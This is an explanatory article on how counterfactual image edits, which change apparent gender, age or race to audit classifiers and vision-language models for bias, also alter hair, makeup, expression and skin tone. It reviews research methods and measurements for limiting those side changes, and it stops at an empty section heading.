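# Confounding in counterfactual attribute edits: when changing apparent gender or age also changes other cues

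## What does a counterfactual attribute edit set out to test?

In a counterfactual attribute edit, a generative image model changes a person's apparent gender, age or race in a photograph or video. Auditors use these edits to test whether a second model, which judges people from pictures, responds to that attribute.

Suppose a system scores job applicants from their portraits. An auditor takes the portrait of a male applicant, has an image editor make him look like a woman, and runs both pictures through the system. The original scores 0.71 and the edited version 0.58. If the two pictures differ only in apparent gender, apparent gender accounts for the gap of 0.13. But the same edit may also lengthen the hair, add makeup or soften the expression, and the system may have responded to one of those changes.

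The predictor is the scoring system, the editor is the software that alters the portrait, and a counterfactual pair is the original portrait and its altered version. Gender is here a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not affect the score. The editor can change only apparent gender or age, meaning what a viewer perceives, because a picture has no gender identity or date of birth.

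Researchers already run tests close to the hiring case. *PopResume* (2026) examined vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, as résumé screeners. Attaching a synthetic profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect of demographic attributes on the score in 8 of 20 evaluation cases. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a portrait, an occupation and a standardized biography, and had it recommend a salary in dollars. The portraits came from 48 real photographs, each edited into ten versions, one for each combination of five races and two genders. In a separate task, the models chose between two versions of the same photograph. They tended to pick the male version as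 the higher earner and the female version as the safer person to approach.

### Why auditors edit pictures instead of comparing groups

An auditor could skip the editing and compare the average scores for portraits of real men and real women. That comparison is easy and uses authentic pictures, but the two sets of photographs differ in many ways besides gender. Men and women tend to wear different clothes and hairstyles, and they may stand in front of different backgrounds. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the averages.

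Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, show how this goes wrong in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a well-known test set of portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa. Almost none of its light-skinned women have short hair. A gender classifier that tends to misclassify short-haired women will therefore make more mistakes on dark-skinned women in this set, even if skin colour plays no part in its errors. When the researchers compared error rates on real portraits, they found apparent biases by gender and skin colour. When they generated synthetic faces and varied the attributes deliberately, the errors followed gender, hair length, age and facial hair. An engineer who relied only on the real portraits might have collected more pictures of dark-skinned women when the classifier needed more variety in hair.

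Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that manipulating gender can show that it affects accuracy, while comparing groups in a collected dataset can show only that accuracy differs between the female and male faces in that dataset.

The idea is older than image editing. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications that match in everything except a signal of gender or race. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains that if employers respond differently, they must be taking gender or race into account, "as nothing else could explain the difference". *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) cites a famous example in which faculty members assessed identical résumés for a laboratory manager's job, under the name John or Jennifer, and favoured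 John.

A researcher who changes one word on a résumé can read the rest of the page to confirm that nothing else changed. A portrait test follows the same logic but lacks that check, which is the résumé test's main safeguard. An image editor may redraw thousands of pixels to make a face look female, and nothing in the file marks which changes affect gender and which affect hair or expression.

### Counterfactual fairness

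The standard definition of what the auditor is after comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

$$\Pr\left[\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x,a\right]=\Pr\left[\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x,a\right]$$

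for every output $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the protected attribute could take. Here $a$ is the person's actual protected attribute and $x$ stands for the other observed features. $\hat{Y}_{a}$ is the predictor's output with the attribute as it is, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the output it would give if the attribute had been $a'$. The formula deals in probabilities because the output may also depend on background factors that nobody observes and that none of the observed features cause. Both sides carry the same condition, $x$ and $a$, because both concern the same kind of individual: someone with the features and the attribute that were in fact observed. Equal average scores for men and women would not satisfy the definition, since it applies person by person.

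Computing the right-hand side requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which. One first infers the likely background factors from what is known about the person, then sets the protected attribute to its new value, and finally recomputes every feature that depends on the attribute, along with the predictor's output.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour charges members of this group more, even though it does not use race. Changing a customer's race in the causal graph changes the likely colour of their car, and therefore the price, so the pricing is not counterfactually fair.

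The definition therefore allows features caused by the attribute to change with it, whereas "everything else equal" requires them to stay fixed. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) give the example of a male loan applicant. If he had been a woman, his income would probably have been different too, because gender affects job opportunities.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) apply the rule to portraits in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* The edit must change the protected attribute and may change what that attribute causes, such as a beard or the hairline when the attribute is sex. The person's identity and all other features must stay the same. Where to draw that line is disputed, and Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that, for race, the answer depends on which effect researchers want to measure.

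Nobody has a complete causal graph of a face, so an auditor who works with pictures skips the three-step calculation and uses an image editor to produce the result. The edited portrait stands in for the picture that would have existed if the applicant had looked like a woman, and the quality of the test depends on how closely the two match.

### Two numbers from a set of pairs

With a set of counterfactual pairs in hand, auditors usually compute one of two quantities. Let $x_i$ be an original picture, $x_i'$ its edited version, $f$ the predictor's score and $n$ the number of pairs. The mean score difference is

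$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i')-f(x_i)\right].$$

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) call this measure score sensitivity in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, and used it to test a smile classifier. The sign shows whether an edit raised or lowered the score, so every edit should run in the same direction, for example from male to female. If half the pairs run the other way, a consistent penalty for women will cancel out in the average.

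Many predictors return a label in place of a score, or turn the score into a yes or no at some threshold. For these, the counterfactual disparity is the share of pairs on which the answer changes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i')\neq\hat{y}(x_i)\right],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer and the bracketed term counts 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise. Jung and colleagues measured a disparity of 10.26% for a classifier that recognizes blond hair, trained in the ordinary way, when the edit changed the apparent sex of the person. For a smile classifier on another set of faces, the figure was 18.06%. A person's sex should have no bearing on either answer.

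Either quantity can be zero when the other is not. Suppose an auditor has 100 pairs and the system invites everyone who scores at least 0.50. In one outcome, the edit raises 20 applicants from 0.45 to 0.55, lowers another 20 from 0.55 to 0.45 and leaves the remaining 60 unchanged. The mean score difference is zero, but the disparity is 40%. In another outcome, the edit raises all 100 applicants from 0.60 to 0.70. The mean difference is 0.10, but the disparity is zero because the system invites everyone both before and after the edit.

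Disparity also depends on how many faces in the sample score close to the threshold. Denton and colleagues saw much larger effects when they restricted their test to faces that the smile classifier had scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also counted changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from changes in the opposite direction, a distinction that a single disparity figure omits.

### How the editor makes the second picture

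An editor is a generative model, a program that has learned from a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. Older studies in this field mostly used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, a small change to the latent code produces a small change in the picture.

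To edit a face with the generator, one needs to know which change to its latent code makes it look, say, younger. Denton and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Smiling", "Young", "Heavy Makeup" and "Male". They trained another network, an encoder, to estimate each picture's latent code, then fitted a linear classifier to separate the codes of pictures labelled "Young" from the rest. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the attribute direction for youth. If $z$ is the code of a face, $G$ the generator and $d$ the attribute direction, then $G(z+\lambda d)$ is the edited face, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. Because the direction comes entirely from the labelled photographs, it reflects which features go with the label "Young" among celebrities, and Denton and colleagues warn that the latent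 space contains no model of what causes what.

Newer studies mostly use text-guided diffusion editors. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. In these editors, the original picture and a written instruction guide those steps, so the auditor can type what should change. Jung and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 editor, on photographs from two face collections, CelebA and LFW. Chen and colleagues used a much newer model, Google's Nano Banana Pro. Their fixed prompt limited the changes to race and gender and told the editor to preserve clothing, pose, facial expression and approximate age. It still allowed small adjustments to hairstyle or accessories where the picture would otherwise look implausible.

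### The edit as a compound treatment

In statistics, confounding usually means that a common cause affects both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, illness influences both who takes the drug and who dies, so the drug may look harmful when it helps. The portrait test doesn't have this problem, because the auditor decides which pictures to edit regardless of the applicant's traits, and the same predictor scores both versions. The difference between the two scores is therefore a causal effect of the edit.

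The trouble is that the edit may change several things at once, and that makes it a compound treatment. Write $t$ for the applicant's apparent gender, together with whatever features may properly change with it, and $u$ for all the other features of the picture that could influence the score. The original has the features $(t,u)$. The auditor wants a picture with $(t',u)$, in which only gender has changed, and receives one with $(t',u')$. So the auditor wants to know

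$$f(t',u)-f(t,u)$$

and measures

$$f(t',u')-f(t,u).$$

The two agree if the editor changed nothing else, so that $u'=u$, or if the predictor gives the same score with $u'$ as with $u$. The differences between $u$ and $u'$ are side changes. A confounded edit is one whose side changes affect the predictor's score. The gap in scores is then real, but the auditor cannot attribute it to gender alone.

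In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) study a problem with the same structure in unedited photographs: whether a night-time setting makes protests look more violent. Raters did not choose which pictures they saw, so the assignment was sound. But night-time pictures more often contain fire, smoke and police, each of which can raise the rating. When Imai and Nakamura adjusted for the pictures' other features, the estimated effect of night fell by more than half. They call such features "confounding features", although the confounding comes from what else is in the picture rather than from who saw it. Their method assumes that one could change the feature of interest without changing the confounding features, which is what a counterfactual edit has to do in each picture.

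In epidemiology, *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) applies the term "compound treatment" to treatments that can be carried out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity", which might mean diet, exercise or surgery. That sense also fits the portrait test. Two editors can follow the instruction "Make this man look like a woman" differently, one with longer hair and one with makeup, and the same predictor may score the results differently. Jung and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix tended to remove makeup when it altered feminine features. They did not regard makeup as a sex characteristic, but they allowed such changes to avoid discarding pairs for that reason alone. A classifier that responds to makeup can therefore show a disparity on their pictures even if it ignores every feature they count as a sex characteristic.

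As Denton and colleagues noted in 2019, a large difference between the two scores could mean that the predictor responds to the attribute or to something else that the edit changed. Many other things could change, including attractiveness. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested seven multimodal models on more than 900 face images in 91 scenarios and found that attractiveness influenced their decisions, in ways that also depended on gender, age and race. If the edit made the applicant less attractive as well as making him look like a woman, that could explain some or all of the 0.13 drop in his score.

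## Why does editing gender or age change other features?

An image editor learns what "female" or "old" looks like from photographs, where these attributes are correlated with others. In three widely used collections of portraits, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the women tended to have longer hair and look younger than the men. An editor that has learned such patterns tends to reproduce them when someone changes a single attribute. The procedure that turns the request into a picture causes other unintended changes. Developers have tried remedies for both problems, but each involves a trade-off.

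### Attribute directions that are not perpendicular

In a GAN, an edit moves the latent code of a face along an attribute direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, worked out what happens when two such directions are not at right angles. They treat the strength of an attribute in the picture as proportional to how far the code lies along that attribute's direction. Let $z$ be the code, $n_1$ the direction for the target attribute and $n_2$ the direction for some other attribute, both of length 1. The two strengths are

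$$s_1=\lambda_1\,n_1^{T}z,\qquad s_2=\lambda_2\,n_2^{T}z,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ convert distance into strength. A step of size $\alpha$ along $n_1$ changes $s_1$ by $\lambda_1\alpha$. It also changes $s_2$ by $\lambda_2\alpha\,n_1^{T}n_2$, and $n_1^{T}n_2$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. The second attribute stays put only if that cosine is zero.

Suppose that the directions for gender and hair length have a cosine of 0.4, and count both attributes in steps along their own direction. One step towards "female" then changes gender by 1 and lengthens the hair by 0.4. Shen and colleagues' remedy is to subtract from the gender direction its projection onto the hair direction, meaning the part that the two directions share:

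$$n_{\text{new}}=n_{\text{gender}}-0.4\,n_{\text{hair}}.$$

A step along the new direction changes hair length by $0.4-0.4\times1=0$ and gender by $1-0.4\times0.4=0.84$. The auditor therefore needs about 1.19 steps to make the face look as female as one step along the original direction did.

To measure these cosines, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, an early GAN for high-resolution images. They scored them with an attribute classifier and fitted each direction to a sample of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces.

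| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation among generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

A longer version of the study, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), compared the generated faces with the photographs used to train PGGAN and found nearly the same correlations between attributes in both. The angles between directions therefore follow from the training photographs, in which older men often wear glasses. Different training photographs lead to different side changes. Smiling and gender were almost unrelated in the celebrity photographs used to train PGGAN, but they were correlated in the Flickr photographs used to train a later generator, StyleGAN.

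When Shen and colleagues used the original directions to make faces older, the faces also turned male. Subtracting the gender component from the age direction largely stopped this. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the same method to stop shorter hair from making their generated faces look more masculine. But each additional attribute held fixed reduces the intended change per step. At the cosines in the table, holding both age and eyeglasses fixed would leave about 0.63 of the gender change per step.

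The correction also holds only to first order, because a picture does not change in proportion to its code. Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well near the boundary between two classes, such as male and female, but that beyond about five units from it, the face no longer looked like the same person. An auditor who takes longer steps to make up for the lost gender change moves closer to that limit.

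The problem is worse in StyleGAN, which converts each latent code into a second code before generating the image. In the space of these second codes, nearly all the attribute directions are perpendicular to one another, yet making a face look older still added glasses. According to Shen and colleagues, StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included glasses, and this direction happened to be perpendicular to the separate glasses direction. The age direction's projection onto the glasses direction was therefore close to zero, so subtracting it had almost no effect.

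A cosine of zero is therefore poor evidence that an edit leaves other attributes unchanged. A better check is to run the attribute classifier again on the edited pictures, as *InterFaceGAN* did. In StyleGAN's second space, an ageing edit raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20 and the male score by only 0.03. Scoring the pictures can also show that one attribute affects another more than the reverse, which a cosine cannot show because it is the same in both directions. In PGGAN, ageing a face raised its eyeglasses score by 0.08, while adding glasses raised its age score by 0.19. Adding glasses also raised the male score (by 0.37) more than the eyeglasses score (by 0.24).

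### A makeup edit that changed hair and beards

Denton and colleagues found the same geometry when they audited their smile classifier. They fit each direction using 800 latent codes for faces with the attribute and 800 for faces without it. Because they knew that many CelebA labels are correlated, they balanced both groups by the "Male" label and by smiling, so that the direction for makeup, for example, would not include a smile.

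The first precaution seems to have worked. Mouths and expressions stayed the same along many of the directions, including those for youth and heavy makeup, but the classifier's answer still changed for some faces. The second precaution, balancing the examples used to fit the direction, worked less well. Moving along the makeup direction often changed hair style or colour, and sometimes changed hair length or added or removed a beard. Balancing did not affect the generator, which had learned from the unbalanced photographs, in which makeup, long hair and smooth chins go together.

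When an edit adds makeup, changes the hair and removes a beard, any of these changes could raise the smile score, and it is hard to tell which one did. In Denton and colleagues' results on real photographs, the classifier wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without it. It made the same mistake on 15.3% of unsmiling faces without a beard and 10.7% of those with one.

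They proposed showing people both pictures and asking which attributes seem to differ, to tell these causes apart. They left that experiment to later work and relied on their own inspection. They considered some accompanying changes appropriate, such as changes in hair colour or baldness along the direction for youth.

Denton and colleagues also declined to edit the "Male" attribute. CelebA divides everyone into two genders, and its celebrities display a narrow range of gender expression. An edit based on that label would therefore change a set of features that viewers conventionally read as signs of gender, and publishing the results could suggest that men and women ought to look that way. They recommended editing observable features, such as a beard, instead. Doing so avoids much of the confounding but doesn't answer the hiring auditor's question about gender.

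Developers still use linear directions in newer generators. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) fits them for baldness, beards and rosy cheeks in models that produce new pictures of a given person. It reports that the classifier used to find a direction may rely on a few highly predictive numbers in the code and miss the rest of the attribute. Comparing the average codes of faces with and without the attribute gives a broader direction, but it is too imprecise for subtle edits.

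Other recent work limits how much of the code an edit may change. In one example from *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), an existing editor gave a man a fringe but also added visible makeup and changed his face somewhat. Confining the edit to a few parts of the code produced the fringe without the makeup. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state as many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its example pictures, faces keep their glasses as they age.

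### Encoders that hide the attribute

A developer can also train the editor to keep gender out of the code, rather than look for a gender direction in a code that contains everything. *Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) builds on a 2017 design of this kind, the Fader Network. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the photograph from that code and a separate number $a$ for gender, so that $D(E(x),a)\approx x$. During training, a second network learns to predict the person's gender from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail. To edit a face, the developer keeps the code and changes $a$.

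Even with this separation, the decoder reintroduces correlations from the dataset. If women in the training photographs smile more, a smile helps predict gender, so training pushes the encoder to remove some information about the smile too. The decoder must then infer the missing information from $a$, and its best guess for a woman is a broader smile. Changing $a$ therefore changes the expression, even though the code contains no information about gender.

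To limit changes to other features, Joo and Kärkkäinen trained the decoder with separate inputs for attributes such as smiling and age, and held these fixed while they varied gender or race. They then located the facial skin in each photograph and pasted only that region of the edited picture back into the original, which left the hair and background unchanged.

They used this editor to test four commercial image-labeling services: Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Clarifai. They searched Google Images for 129 job titles, adding words such as "female" or "Asian" to get a more varied set of people. They made seven versions of each photograph, with $a$ running from −2 (very feminine) to 2 (very masculine). The training photographs covered only −1 to 1, so the outermost versions are extrapolations.

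For each label they computed the share of pictures that received it at each of the seven steps and divided by the share at the neutral step, $a=0$:

$$z_k=\frac{y_k}{y_{\text{neutral}}},\qquad y_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the service gives the label to } x_k^{i}\right].$$

Here $x_k^{i}$ is version $k$ of photograph $i$, and $n$ is the number of photographs. The "gender slope" is the slope of the line that best fits $z_k$ against $a$. Amazon's slope of 0.113 for "attorney" means that the label's frequency rose by about 11% of its neutral rate with each unit of masculinity.

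| Service | More frequent on feminine faces | More frequent on masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fashion model (−0.262), secretary (−0.14), nurse (−0.073) | Blue-collar worker (0.056), engineer (0.038) |
| Amazon | Nurse (−0.031) | Attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |
| IBM | Television reporter (−0.155), nurse (−0.046) | Scientist (0.254), cardiologist (0.140) |
| Clarifai | Secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268) | Film director (0.342), surgeon (0.087) |

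Most of these slopes match familiar stereotypes, but IBM's service returned "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often for feminine faces. Overall, the services' labels varied less with race than with gender. Joo and Kärkkäinen listed only labels with a clear slope, out of the thousands of concepts the services recognize, so the table cannot show how common such slopes are. The services may also have changed since 2020.

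The hair, clothes and background stayed the same, so they cannot explain these slopes. This controls for confounding better than editing the whole picture would, but makeup and stubble could still confound the results because they lie on the facial skin, inside the region that the edit may change. Keeping everything else fixed also means that the slopes measure only the response to a feminine face with the person's existing haircut, while many people signal gender largely through hair and clothes.

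Later editors have automated this kind of masking. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) restricts each edit to the regions that matter for the attribute. In its developers' tests on a model with known biases, its edited pictures reproduced the biases seen with real photographs more closely than other editors' pictures did.

### Rebalancing a whole set of pictures

A mask cannot help when the unwanted feature lies inside the region that has to change. Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, correct the correlation across a set of pictures instead. Their example is hair colour in CelebA, where blond hair is more common among women. The pictures of women in a collection follow the distribution

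$$P(y\mid \text{woman})=\sum_{h}P(y\mid h,\text{woman})\,P(h\mid \text{woman}),$$

where $y$ is a picture and $h$ a hair colour. Dance and colleagues want pictures of women in which hair colour is as common as in the collection as a whole:

$$P^{*}(y)=\sum_{h}P(y\mid h,\text{woman})\,P(h).$$

The two distributions differ only in the weight given to each hair colour. If half of the women but only 30% of all people in the collection are blond, some of the blond women need darker hair. The researchers train a "deconfounding flow", a model that gradually turns pictures from the first distribution into pictures from the second. Because the distributions are so similar, the flow needs to learn only the changes in hair and can leave most of each picture unchanged.

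One test of the flow used about 20,000 CelebA pictures, selected so that sex and hair colour were strongly linked. The flow reduced the statistical distance to the target distribution by roughly 40–50%. A similar model that started from random noise produced pictures much further from the target than the originals were.

An auditor can use the method to compare averages between women and men with the same mix of hair colours, but not to produce counterfactual pairs. The flow never changes anyone's sex, and Dance and colleagues state that an output does not show what a particular person would have looked like. The method also corrects only labelled features, and each of them must occur in both groups. If no man in the collection wore makeup, the flow would have no examples of men with makeup to train on.

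### Guidance that strengthens every attribute at once

Diffusion editors can produce side changes even when the attributes are unrelated in the training photographs. At each denoising step, the model usually predicts the noise in the current picture twice, once with a description of the desired picture and once without. Classifier-free guidance, the standard method, then exaggerates the difference between the two:

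$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+\omega\left[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the description, $\varnothing$ is an empty description and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. At a guidance weight $\omega$ of 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the description. At 2.5, it pushes the picture two and a half times as hard towards whatever the description contains. Developers raise the weight because the requested change is often too faint otherwise.

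Editing gender or age can change other features because guidance strengthens every attribute in the description, not only the edited one. If we change "male" to "female" for a portrait of a young, smiling man, the description becomes "female", "young" and "smiling", and a guidance weight of 2.5 strengthens all three. The new face looks clearly female, but it may also look younger than the original and smile more broadly. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribute amplification. In one of its examples, making a man look female also strengthened the smile. In another, adding a smile made the person look older and added glasses.

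Their remedy is to split the description into groups and give each group its own weight:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+\omega_{\text{aff}}\left[\epsilon(x_t,c_{\text{aff}})-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\right]+\omega_{\text{inv}}\left[\epsilon(x_t,c_{\text{inv}})-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\right].$$

The affected group, $c_{\text{aff}}$, contains the edited attribute and anything it causes. The invariant group, $c_{\text{inv}}$, contains what should stay the same. In the portrait example, the auditor would put "female" in the first group with a weight of, say, 2.5, and "young" and "smiling" in the second with a weight of 1. The diffusion model needs no further training.

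To measure the effect, Xia and colleagues tested how well a separate classifier could tell which pictures were supposed to have an attribute. They took better recognition of the edited attribute as a sign of a stronger edit, and better recognition of any other attribute as amplification. They express both as changes from a guidance weight of 1. When they edited smiles in celebrity portraits, factored guidance raised recognition of the smile by 13.1 points and lowered recognition of sex by 1.5. An earlier diffusion method with a single weight raised recognition of the smile by 12.9 points, but it also raised recognition of sex by 3.0. Factored guidance therefore halved the size of the unintended change without weakening the edit.

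The contrast was greater on chest X-rays. When the edit changed the patient's sex, the other attributes changed by 0.6 points with factored guidance, compared with 10.7 points with ordinary guidance. The edit itself gained 7.6 points.

These results come from models with a separate input for each attribute. An editor that follows typed instructions lacks these separate inputs, so the method does not transfer directly. Someone must also decide in advance which attributes belong in which group, and Xia and colleagues chose the weights by trial. More importantly for an audit, the invariant group can protect only the attributes assigned to it. The portrait model had inputs for smiling, sex and youth, but none for makeup or hair length. If the model has learned that women wear makeup, a higher weight on "female" may well add more makeup.

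Developers of text-guided editors have found simpler substitutes for separate weights. *Text Slider* (2025) trains a control for apparent age with a list of concepts to preserve, which includes five racial groups and both genders. *VIBE* (2026) filters the image pairs used to train a new editor. Its developers made many of the pairs with sliders of this kind and estimated the person's age and gender in both images. They kept a pair only if gender stayed the same and, unless age was the target, apparent age changed by no more than three years. Both methods cover gender and age, the attributes auditors care about most, but neither guards against changes in makeup or hairstyle.

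Recent comparisons still show side changes. In the tests of *LatRef-Diff* (2026), earlier editors often altered eyeglasses when they aged a face, and one also changed gender cues. Another changed the shape of the mouth when it made a face look less male, and a predictor of friendliness or mood could easily respond to the altered mouth.

### Combinations that the editor has rarely seen

Sometimes an editor leaves the target attribute unchanged. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built C-VCE, an editor with a layer of named concepts in the middle of a diffusion model (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*). The layer estimates whether the face is smiling, young, bearded and so on. A user overrides one of these estimates, and the model completes the picture to match. A mask limits the changes to the regions that matter for the chosen concept.

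C-VCE works on most requests. When the researchers asked for a smile, a separate classifier found one in 97.9% of the edited pictures. But when they asked for beards on women, a combination that hardly occurs in CelebA, the classifier found a beard in only 1.3% of the pictures, because C-VCE had suppressed the edit and returned faces much like the originals.

Oueslati and colleagues compared it with L-DVCE, in which an outside classifier steers the picture towards the requested attribute at each denoising step, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. L-DVCE produced a recognizable beard in 74.8% of cases, but many of the beards looked pasted on, and stronger steering made the pictures worse. In the smile experiment, pushing L-DVCE towards a perfect success rate roughly doubled a standard measure of distance from real photographs, from about 12 to more than 24.

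In an audit, a suppressed edit can make a predictor look fair when it isn't. If an edit meant to add beards to 100 women fails on 99 of them, the predictor receives two nearly identical pictures of each of those 99 women and gives both nearly the same score, however strongly it responds to beards. The auditor can catch this by checking that the target attribute changed in each pair.

Side changes can closely follow the training photographs, rather than any judgement about whether hair or makeup belongs to gender. When the same editor made women look male, it removed their makeup but left long hair alone, since CelebA includes men with long hair. If it had been trained on a collection where men had short hair and some wore makeup, it might have shortened the hair and kept the makeup.

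### Plausible edits and isolated edits

An isolated edit changes only the target attribute, while a plausible edit produces a picture that could have come from the same collection as the real ones. Suppose the auditor starts with a picture that has target attribute $t$ and other features $u$, and wants one with $(t',u)$. An editor designed to produce plausible pictures tends to replace $u$ with features $u'$ that commonly occur with $t'$. If $u$ is also common among people with $t'$, as with a smile, an edit can be both isolated and plausible. These aims conflict when $u$ and $t'$ seldom occur together, as with a full beard on a woman.

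When an edit changes only one attribute, the auditor knows what caused a change in the score, but the edited picture may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. If a hiring system gives a low score to a feminine face pasted under a man's haircut, the cause may be gender, the unusual combination, or even a visible seam around the skin. A plausible edit avoids most of these problems but brings the confounding back, because hair, makeup and expression change along with gender.

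Most of the remedies favour either isolation or plausibility at some expense to the other. Subtracting projections and pasting back only the skin favour isolation. C-VCE favours plausibility, while L-DVCE gives up some plausibility to force the requested change. In the celebrity portraits, however, factored guidance both reduced the side changes and brought the edited pictures closer to real ones. Some side changes are therefore faults of the procedure that can be fixed with little loss of plausibility.

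The rest come from attributes that really occur together, so a better procedure may not be enough. Someone has to decide which attributes should change, for instance by drawing a causal graph, as *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) does for its editor. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) reports a case where that choice is unclear. Its model learns to carry over one attribute of a picture at a time, but when it transferred Vincent van Gogh's identity to new scenes, his hairstyle mostly came with it. More training pictures of hairstyles might help separate the two, but the paper leaves open whether hairstyle is part of a person's identity.

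## How much else changes, and how is it measured?

Recent editors still change features they weren't asked to change. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) audited three editors from 2025 whose weights anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They took 84 portraits from FairFace, a set of photographs labeled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Each editor applied each of 20 written instructions to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures in total.

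Ten of the instructions specified an occupation, such as executive, surgeon or cleaner. The other ten specified a condition or situation, such as using a wheelchair, being thirty years older or standing near a food distribution point. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then compared each edited picture with the original. They found lighter skin in 62–71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

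These figures show that editors change attributes they were not told to change, but they don't measure how much this happens in gender edits, because the editors were never told to change gender. "Make this man look like a woman" might lighten skin more or less than "make this person an executive". Many of the instructions also included new clothes and settings, and the same skin can look lighter in a brighter room. The editors were also never told to leave a portrait unchanged, a test that would have shown how much redrawing alone changes a face.

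Thirty people checked 500 of the pictures, with three people rating each one. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and 4 means slightly lighter, their ratings averaged 3.18–3.22, depending on the editor. The AI judges' ratings of the same pictures averaged 3.46–3.64. People also saw skin get lighter on average, but the shift they saw was only about a third as large.

The scoring rule may explain part of the difference. When the two AI judges were one step apart, Seo and colleagues averaged their scores and rounded halves up. A split between "no change" and "slightly lighter" therefore counted as lightening, but a split between "no change" and "slightly darker" counted as no change. The judges also received each person's race label with the pictures, which may have influenced them. The 62–71% figure is probably higher than the share of cases in which people would notice lighter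 skin. The difference between racial groups is better supported, because the human ratings also showed it.

A supplementary test is more relevant to gender. FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit edited portraits to match 50 sentences about occupations, and 84% and 86% of the results, respectively, fitted the gender stereotype for the job. But most of the sentences contain a pronoun that also fits the stereotype, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that only followed the word "he" would produce the same result.

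Seo and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift. They had Gemini describe each person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and put this description before the instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, the score for apparent change of race fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits and 0.06 for White portraits. The score for carrying out the requested edit also fell, by 0.43.

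The size of this benefit is uncertain. FLUX.2-dev's average race-change score was initially 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could not have fallen by more than 0.62. Yet the reported reductions average 0.87 across seven racial groups of almost equal size. Those reductions may describe only some of the portraits. It is more believable that the editor preserves more of a person's appearance, but makes a weaker edit, when the instruction spells out that appearance.

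### Filtering out the bad pairs

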